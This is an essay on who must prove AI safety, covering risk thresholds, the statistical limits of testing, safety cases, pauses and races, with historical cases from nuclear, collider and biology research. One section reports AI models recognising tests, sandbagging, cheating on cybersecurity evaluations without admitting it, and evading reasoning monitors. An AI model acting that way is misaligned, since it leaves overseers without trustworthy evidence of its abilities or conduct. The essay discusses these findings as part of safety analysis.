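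Supporters reply that every decision to release a model already implies a limit on risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that companies set this limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards, in a way most outsiders cannot see. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies are already making difficult value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations.

This reply justifies stating a limit but does not make the estimates more reliable. Aaronson could say how much risk he would tolerate before estimating how much there was, and a regulator can likewise choose a total of 1% without knowing whether the industry will stay within it. In the study that Lohn cites, the sceptics put the risk from AI at 0.1%, which would fit within that total, while the worried participants put it at 25%, which would be 25 times the limit.

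A written limit is still useful, because a company that sets one in advance cannot easily raise it after seeing an unwelcome result, and outsiders can add up the risks that different companies are willing to take. But while the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and irreversible. If an estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, a developer with a share of 0.01% should release a model only if its estimated risk is 0.001% or less.

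## How much safety testing and argument can show

A developer whose share of an error budget is 0.01% has to show that its model stays within that share. The most direct way is to test the model many times and count the failures. If the model never fails, the number of tests determines how low a risk the developer can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failure and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

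(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would complete n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. Demonstrating the aviation target of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a developer would need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate above 0.01%.

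For an AI model, the 0.01% covers everything that happens between release and retirement. If people will use the model a billion times, the risk per use has to be below 1 in 10 trillion. Showing that takes 30 trillion test uses, which is 30,000 times the number of uses the model will ever get.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. Trials for a catastrophic risk cannot include the catastrophe itself, so testers have to look for a lesser sign, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a sealed computer, and then argue about how often that sign would lead to disaster.

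### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before its first failure, so engineers would have to test one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see it fail.

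One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix but on only 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the fewest failures remain longest, so each improvement takes more testing than the one before.

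The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Testing also cannot confirm independence at the required level. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failures.

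Butler and Finelli found one exception, in which a system receives only one input a day and engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second. Testing to the same target then takes about 16 months. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also identifies a meaningful case in which engineers can measure software reliability, but does not expect this to be practical for every system.

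The other 1993 paper put the problem in terms of belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The observer should give it a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who is more confident than this must have some other reason.

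Littlewood and Strigini examined the other reasons engineers give for trusting software. A good track record gives limited assurance, because a method that has succeeded in all of ten projects has, by a similar calculation, only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the world. Even combined, these kinds of evidence did not come close to showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

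Records from many copies over many years confirm that some complex products reach very high reliability, but this is difficult to know in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and the program that checked the results.

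### The chance that the argument is wrong

When trials cannot settle the matter, people rely on arguments from theory. An argument may conclude that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

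The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the stated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is flawed. Suppose the stated risk is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, so the total risk is about 100 times the stated figure.

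| Stated risk | Total risk, with the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10 million |

The last two rows are almost the same, so making the calculated risk a thousand times lower barely reduces the total. Reducing it substantially would require a sounder argument or a lower risk if the argument fails.

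A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is a fairly low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

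A stated risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall, so the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk holds for a stated risk of 50% but not for one this small. Ord and colleagues accept another objection, that no argument can ever remove the second term, but point out that adding an independent argument can shrink it, because both arguments would then have to fail.

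### The atmosphere and the colliders

The physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had to rely on argument, because a test could itself cause the disaster. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later discussed this fear with the writer Pearl Buck. In a 1959 article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation had put it "slightly less".

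No such calculation seems to have existed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in the physicists' 1946 report from which to derive a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made up the figure and that it was far too high. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

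The physicists argued that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear fusion could supply it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb exploded. Scientists measured this in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so that assumption had overstated the risk.

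In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high, so expertise and care do not make the chance of a flaw negligible.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The 1999 *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" such disasters. The Moon's survival was also evidence of safety, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions there for billions of years. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* used the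 observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Its main upper limit on the risk was 1 in 50 million over ten years.

Kent objected mainly to how the physicists had interpreted their limits. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 deaths on average. The first version of the RHIC review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew that description after Kent criticised it, but he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek fresh approval. These were upper limits, so the real risk may have been zero, but the reviewers had called them reassuring without first asking how low the risk needed to be. Kent calculated that the limit would have to be about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year to be consistent with existing radiation rules.

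The argument from cosmic rays also had a gap that nobody noticed until RHIC had been running for five years. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, everyone alive to examine the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but until then the laboratory had been relying on an incomplete argument.

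For the larger collider near Geneva, the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found that microscopic black holes posed "no conceivable danger". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at a conference. No argument deserves that much confidence, because the chance that it contains an error is far greater than 10<sup>−40</sup>.

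Mangano and Steven Giddings gave a better reply in a 2008 paper, with three arguments. Black holes this small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would long ago have trapped those made by cosmic rays and survived. If both arguments failed, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

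Ord and colleagues still thought the case for the collider was incomplete. If people would accept at most 1,000 deaths on average and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This standard may be too strict, because a mistake in the safety report would not have been a reason to expect a disaster. Several speculative ideas about physics would still have had to be true at once.

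AI is different in both respects. Nothing like an AI model has been running in nature for billions of years, and many experts think that a powerful model without adequate safeguards would be dangerous. Suppose one regulator thinks that a model would carry a 0.1% risk if its safety argument were wrong, and another thinks 25%. To keep the total risk no higher than 0.01%, the first can accept a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, while the second can accept only a 0.04% chance. They could agree on how good the argument is and still reach opposite decisions.

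### Why tests of AI show less than their number suggests

Developers can run 30,000 short tests without much difficulty, because they can run many copies of a model at once, but making those tests resemble real use is much harder. After release, people connect a model to tools, data and other models that the testers did not have, and some try to make it misbehave. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no method for predicting a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

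Dangerous abilities can also appear months after a model's release, as people learn to get more out of it by writing better instructions, giving it more computing time or training it further. A test shows only the abilities that the testers managed to draw out.

The tests are also not independent of one another, so thirty thousand questions that differ only in wording may provide no more evidence than a few hundred that differ in substance. Every update to the system weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce a worse one.

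An AI model, unlike a flight computer, may behave better when engineers are watching. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it recognises 99% of tests. Only 300 of 30,000 failure-free trials then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. A model might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, and testers would then record that it lacked the ability.

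Evidence from 2026 supports these worries. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that models did not reliably admit it (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so tests can err in either direction. The news site Transformer reports that one of OpenAI's newest models often recognised that it was being tested, which made an outside evaluator less confident in its own results.

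One remedy is to watch models while they work and read the reasoning they write down. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the institute, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI has also found that its recent models could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told them to do so. OpenAI says the newer model breaks safety restrictions less often overall than an earlier one.

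Testing is still useful because a single clear failure can prove that a model is dangerous, though even thousands of successes cannot prove it safe. Tests therefore suit a prove-danger-first rule but can support only part of a prove-safety-first case. They are most reassuring for weak models. If skilled testers have tried hard to get a model to help with a biological weapon and it plainly lacks the knowledge, its motives hardly matter. As models improve, developers can no longer rely on this argument and have to show that a model capable of harm will not cause it, which is much harder.

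### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help a novice build a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller ones. The developer might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests, that filters catch most of the dangerous answers it still gives, and that nobody could steal the model and remove the filters. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the developer must explain why the claims together are enough.

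*Affirmative safety*, the 2024 paper that suggested probability limits for several AI catastrophes, applies this idea to high-risk AI. A developer would have to make a positive case that its activities keep the risk below limits set by a regulator. Reporting that tests had found no problem would not be enough. The technical evidence would cover the model's outputs, its internal workings and how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to provide evidence about its organisation, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

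Examining a model's internal workings and writing out the argument for its safety both improve on test results alone. If researchers learn to read those workings well enough, they might detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A written argument makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can challenge a particular step instead of disputing a general assurance.

A safety case can also reduce how much anyone has to prove about the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, its designers had to add a separate safety system. If the second system also fails once in 10,000 demands and is independent of the first, the two fail together once in 100 million demands. For AI, this favours backups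 that work differently from the model, such as a physical limit on what it can reach.

Several parts of a safety case still rest on judgement. The developer has to decide when the list of dangers is complete, and no test can confirm that. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the strangelet controversy seems to have begun when a physicist trying to calm fears about black holes mentioned strangelets as another possibility. Someone also has to decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves and how likely the pieces are to share a flaw.

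The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had been flying for over thirty years.

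Ord and colleagues suggest setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. They also recommend checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. An AI developer could do this by stating in advance how many minor failures to expect each month. If ten times as many occurred, the argument about major failures would probably be wrong too. An accurate prediction would be some reassurance, but only if major failures had the same causes as minor ones.

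### When nobody can meet the standard

Critics of rules that require proof of safety first can reply that no technology would pass, since any action has some conceivable chance of leading to disaster. In 1993, the certification standard for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters had found no way to estimate them that they could trust. It called for good engineering practice and documentation instead. If regulators had insisted on statistical proof of no more than one failure per billion hours, they could not have approved computer-controlled airliners that later proved safe.

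Ord and colleagues point out that when there is no plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil seems just as likely to end the world as not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

The airliner example is stronger because it shows that a safety standard can be impossible to meet in advance even for a technology that turns out to be safe. But regulators could approve airliners on incomplete evidence because the industry can learn from crashes. If the first failure would be final, being unable to show that the risk is low enough doesn't justify assuming that it is.

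A regulator who sets a standard that no developer can meet has in effect imposed a ban. The ban may be justified even though no one has done anything wrong, for example if the break-even probability is one in a million and the best available evidence cannot rule out a risk of 1%. But the regulator should then defend it as a ban, by counting the medicines and other benefits that people would lose and explaining why the danger outweighs them. Telling developers that they need only supply the evidence is misleading when everyone knows that no such evidence exists.

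Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view about software in 2011. They wrote that when nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, people can use the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. The last option makes the decision a public one about acceptable risk, which they preferred to overstating the technical evidence. Likewise, a company that cannot show a risk below 1% should say so and argue that 1% is worth taking, instead of presenting a long list of passed tests as if it proved something stronger.

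It would help to follow Kent's advice from the collider dispute by agreeing on the acceptable risk before the experiment and having people with no stake in it assess the evidence. A regulator could also say what evidence would be enough, such as a proven way to detect hidden goals inside a model. If researchers could plausibly produce that evidence within a few years, the standard is a delay with a stated end condition. If nobody can describe evidence that would be enough, the regulator is proposing a permanent ban and has to justify losing the benefits for good.

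## What one actor's restraint achieves when others continue

A regulator's ban binds only the developers under its authority, and a company that holds back cannot make its competitors do the same. When several actors could each cause the catastrophe, restraint by one of them is justified only if it lowers the total probability of catastrophe, not just that actor's share of it.

Suppose a company has built an AI system with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a rival is certain to release one that is just as risky. If the company stops, people still face a 2% risk, so stopping changes nothing. If the rival's system carries a 3% risk, stopping raises the risk by one percentage point.

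Both results assume that releasing the company's system would keep the rival's out, so people would face only one of the two. That could be true if the first powerful system let its owner stop later ones or defend against them. Otherwise the rival releases its system anyway, and people face both risks.

| If the company goes ahead, the rival | Rival's risk | Total risk if the company goes ahead | Total risk if it stops |
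|---|---|---|---|
| never releases | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| never releases | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| releases too | 2% | 4.0% | 2% |
| releases too | 3% | 4.9% | 3% |

If the rival releases its system regardless, stopping lowers the total risk by about two percentage points, provided the two systems' risks are independent. If both systems have the same hidden flaw, the second adds less risk, so stopping achieves less. Anyone who argues that a rival will build the system if they don't should therefore also explain why going ahead would keep the rival from building it too.

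The effect of stopping also depends on how long the company stops. The 3% case assumes it stops long enough for the rival to overtake it. If the rival is six months behind, the company can spend five months on safety and still release first. If that work cuts its risk from 2% to 1.5%, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If the company waited seven months, the rival would release first, at a risk of 3%.

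Neither case allows for the chance that the rival will follow the company's example or agree to stop too. Let c be the risk from the company's system, r the risk from the rival's, and a the chance that the rival stops if the company does. If people would face only one system, stopping lowers the total risk when

(1 − a)r < c

If an actor's own system carries a 2% risk and its rival's carries 3%, restraint lowers the overall risk only if the chance that it leads to agreement is more than one third. If the two systems are equally risky, any chance of agreement is enough. If the rival's risk is 10% and the actor's own is still 2%, the chance has to be more than 80%.

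If the rival releases an equally useful system, patients still get the new medicines, and the loss falls mostly on the shareholders of the company that stopped. Society therefore loses little when stopping does not improve safety.

Two companies can each believe that their own system carries a 2% risk and the other's carries a 3% risk, though at least one of them must be wrong. If each acts on its own estimate, both go ahead, although they could have removed both risks by stopping together.

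### The unilateralist's curse

The more actors who could carry out a harmful act, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge it as good and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how this can happen even when everyone wants only the common good. Suppose five actors each have a 10% chance of making this mistake. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one goes ahead. The decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate of the act's value, and that estimate is probably too high.

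Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England and reportedly said they could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If five regulators must all approve a safe drug and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, patients have a 41% chance of not getting it. An agreement to pause AI has the same weakness, because one company that wrongly thinks the pause unnecessary can break it. Since one developer is enough to release a system, mistakes about whether to release or pause tend to lead to release.

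Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence and having each actor demand a more favourable estimate before acting, in case that actor is the most optimistic of the group. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that people who make this correction largely escape the problem. But to make it, they have to know roughly how many others face the same choice and how large everyone's errors are, and AI developers may not know this.

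A majority vote needs less calculation. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that three or more are wrong is only 0.9%, compared with a 41% chance that at least one is wrong when each decides alone. This is a strong argument for collective rules over private judgement, but a vote gives no protection if all five rely on the same faulty study.

It also matters who votes. A vote among those able to build a dangerous system leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous and never acquired the ability, as well as the millions of people the system would affect. If companies agreed among themselves to release an AI model, they would satisfy a majority rule but would hardly have settled Häggström's question of consent.

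*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not support them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some extra defiance, and that scientists today win prizes for being first. The objection is stronger for leaked documents and unpopular ideas than for an act like Austin's, which nobody could undo.

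### When biologists held back

Biologists have several times agreed to stop, or had to stop, before anyone had shown that their work was dangerous. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. This did little to slow the field, because by 1973 other researchers had found an easier way to join and copy DNA.

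In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues wrote a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, these were giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and combining DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that many of the people doing this work were biochemists with less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous microbes.

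The moratorium held for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants let most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines that every institution it funded had to follow. Private companies complied voluntarily.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the worst fears at Asilomar were greatly overstated. Officials loosened the guidelines as evidence came in, and the technique went on to produce human insulin and vaccines. The moratorium was probably a response to a false alarm, but it did fairly little harm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records, however, that at an earlier meeting the Yale researcher Francis Black had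 warned that precautions would slow the search for ways to control cancer, and thought scientists should accept some risk.

The United States acted without such a consensus in October 2014, when it paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Accidents at government laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax, had made officials doubt that such viruses would stay contained. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The government lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 it ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

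The 2014 pause reduced the total risk less than its effect on American grants would suggest. Laboratories with foreign or private money could continue, so the pause would have reduced the danger only if they did not take up the cancelled work. The 1974 moratorium was less vulnerable to this problem because it reached nearly everyone with the necessary skills.

Scientists have tried to act much earlier on mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form for each main kind of molecule. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and natural predators might be unable to control it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.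 They called on researchers not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they set no end date for this restraint.

The scientists who called for restraint on mirror bacteria thought that making one would take at least another decade, so the call has not yet had to restrain anyone close to succeeding. Researchers who comply give up little, because chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines. Restraint was also easier at the time of Asilomar than it would be today. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules (1975)* noted that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use. AI companies already earn large sums from the systems they would have to hold back.

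### The race with China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Part of his argument is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express reports that he thinks American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones remain free to advance. He wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years by restricting exports of advanced chips, then use that lead to negotiate limits with China.

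The argument combines two dangers. If Chinese developers took fewer precautions, their systems would be more likely to escape control, as in the case where the risk is 3% rather than 2%. But even if American and Chinese systems were equally likely to escape, Amodei would still worry about what an authoritarian government could do with a system that obeyed it. Slowing down could then increase the second danger without changing the first.

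The strength of the argument against restraint depends on the size of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay which says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped for three months, the likely winner would be another American company. If all the leading American companies slowed down together by less than their lead over China, China would still be behind. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies that copy American models, although Amodei wants to stop that copying.

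The lead is short compared with the time that safety may require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk. Even on his figures, this would use up most or all of the lead unless China slowed down too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the work to take many years and therefore argues that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have American developers pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

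So they disagree about both a and the time required. Amodei expects China to negotiate once it is further behind, whereas Lifland expects a gesture that involves sacrifice to help. There is some evidence against both. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". A wider lead might only convince Chinese leaders that the US is following that playbook. However, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires them to give up much less than a pause would.

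Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither cheated. The writer compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. That is a fair reason to doubt that the agreement will happen, but not that it would reduce the risk. If each country expects the other to race, both will race, and each will see its expectation confirmed.

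### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom's model of life expectancy often favours a short pause just before deployment, but he also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may achieve nothing and make people unwilling to try again when a pause would help. One that exempts national security may move research into military programmes, where there is less openness and more interest in weapons. If several countries agree to stop, some may cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

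A pause can also make later progress more sudden. If developers stop training larger models for two years while the computing power available to them doubles each year, the first model after the pause can use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. People will have had no experience with models of intermediate size. A temporary pause may also become permanent, since officials who put off a frightening decision today may have the same reason to put it off next year.

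These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bad rules and military exemptions. A worldwide ban with strict inspection could prevent secret projects, but nobody could build AI elsewhere if the ban lasted too long, and the inspectors might threaten freedom. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

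Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these failures, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the failures also cannot occur together, since a call for a pause that everyone ignores cannot produce a permanent ban. The list is more useful for designing a pause. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely, and a pause late in development is less likely to look pointless. Limits on the growth of computing power would reduce the jump after the pause but require more of the enforcement that Bostrom fears.

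### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even five days would give safety researchers little extra time.

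The AI Futures Project expects more from making developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. That estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

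The forecast of two to three days of delay leaves out two other possible benefits. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Better alignment would lower c, the risk from its own system, and better security would make it harder for a less careful group to get a powerful model without building one.

The delay could also lower the total risk if other companies copied it. Amodei calls this influence a "Race to the Top" and says that rivals often adopt a safety practice after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He admits that the influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Alberto reports that after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made a similar commitment. But a company can admit evaluators without falling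 behind, so this is only limited evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

They would first need to know that the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The critic still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

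The same critic had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, because one of them never would. A conditional pledge protects a company from being the only one to slow down, and if all its rivals made the same pledge and could check each other's compliance, they could slow down together. But a single refusal would free every company from its pledge, so without a law, the least worried company would decide whether the others slowed down.

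## Who has to prove what for advanced AI today

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a company to show that a frontier AI model is safe before training, using or releasing it. Companies follow their own rules, a few state and European laws, and requests from the White House that they find hard to refuse. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for the newest models.

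### What companies do when they cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires more protection for models that reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it added filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. It did rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold. On the same day it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra safeguards.

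OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as though it had that capability, added safeguards and released it.

Both companies required proof of safety before they would release a model without safeguards, but not before releasing one with them. Because the evidence was inconclusive, they added safeguards that changed how people could use the models, then put the models on sale.

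Whether this is cautious enough depends on how well the safeguards work. In the earlier example of 700 undecided technologies, if one catastrophe outweighed a million benefits, safeguards that gave up a tenth of the benefit would be better than a ban only if they prevented more than 99.99% of catastrophes. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability therefore also has to show that its safeguards work well enough, and the company itself judges whether it has done so, as it does for the ability.

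Companies can rewrite their rules too. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to holding back a model it could not make safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals continued. The new policy committed Anthropic to regular risk reports, and to a delay only if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

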